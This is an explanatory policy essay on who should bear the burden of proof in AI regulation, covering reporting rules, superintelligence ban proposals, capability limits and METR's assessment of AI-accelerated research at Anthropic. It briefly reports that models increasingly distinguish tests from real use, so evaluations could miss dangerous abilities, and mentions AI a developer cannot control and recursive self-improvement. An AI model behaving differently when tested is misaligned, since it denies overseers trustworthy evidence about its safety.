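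The paper proposes 15 goals of this kind. For example, developers would register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its rivals. Companies now have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a fault could be used against them in a lawsuit. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

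An example with invented numbers shows why such a rule can be worthwhile when a restriction isn't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Restricting it would avoid a loss of 300 if it is dangerous and cost 100 if it isn't. On average, restricting it now would lose 20, since

0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 100 = −20.

Now suppose that a reporting rule costs 5 and has a 50% chance of revealing a real danger early enough to restrict the system. Its average gain is

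0.2 × 0.5 × 300 − 5 = 25.

The government should therefore require reports but not restrict the system yet. But if warning of the danger would come too late or not at all, the rule would waste 5.

Casper and colleagues argue that the paperwork some developers may complain about is a much lighter burden than a ban, and that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding parts. They also argue that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones, as others may fear, only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information.

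Many people on the other side want similar rules. Bommasani and colleagues had already suggested a registry. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes reducing uncertainty a leading policy goal. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers from around the world also ask governments to set up developer reporting that generates evidence.

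There is still disagreement about costly restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification. They think the justification must be stronger still if a restriction falls on companies that make tools rather than on the criminals who misuse them, or if a government imposes it by emergency powers. They would rather fund the search for flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic biology products, because these measures would help against attackers with or without AI. They also think that keeping powerful models from the public would gain only a few months, because freely available models are close behind. Their argument is strong for criminals who misuse AI, but much weaker for an AI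 that its own developer can't control.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped write it, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

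Waiting doesn't always give governments better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Passing a test is then weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Developers have sometimes taken precautions without proof that a model is dangerous. In 2025, tests couldn't rule out that several companies' new models would help novices make biological weapons, so the companies released them with added safeguards.

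The US government has used short delays in a similar way. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A short delay like this is much less burdensome than a ban and is easy to end, so it takes less evidence to justify. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise favours preserving the government's options while the effects of advanced AI remain deeply uncertain.

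### The burden in actual proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions. Experts are so divided that neither side could meet the burden today, so whichever side has it loses. The statement doesn't specify how much agreement would count as a consensus, and a demanding definition would let a small minority of scientists keep the prohibition in place.

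The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Under a plain ban, evidence that a system is safe matters only if it persuades lawmakers to change the law. When the ban covers traits, the government also has to show only that a system has one of them, not that the system is dangerous. That is easier to prove, but a broad list will catch harmless systems. Reason magazine made this objection in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026). Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

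OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something between the two rules on 30 November, as The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Developers would bear the burden of proof, but only when they reached a limit.

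The proposal depends on measuring models' capabilities well. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If Kaplan is right, a company could make its models much more capable while keeping them under the limit, and so never have to prove anything about its safeguards.

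### What Anthropic knew

In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* claimed there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It concluded there was "plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. Thirteen months later, staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic into how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

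METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The investigators said they wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

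METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. If so, publishing it could have added to the danger METR was studying. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

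Anthropic's own reports had been less informative. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it added that the true factor could plausibly be above 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

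On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up counts. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". By the company's account, then, a law that applied only to observed effects would not have taken effect. Counting expectations gives an earlier warning, but the public has to judge a forecast without most of the evidence behind it.

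Some readers still drew alarming conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, less than a year away. Anthropic's own statement is hard to weigh because the company was about to sell shares, and investors might welcome news that its progress was speeding up. Admitting that it had reached a safety threshold may therefore have been less against its interests than it seems.

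Taxpayers have to prove their income because they keep the records, and by the same reasoning, Anthropic would have to show how fast its research is going. It could do this without helping its rivals. Casper and colleagues propose that governments see developers' documents in full while the public gets a redacted version. A regulator could then have compared the two versions of the August report as soon as Anthropic published the redacted one.
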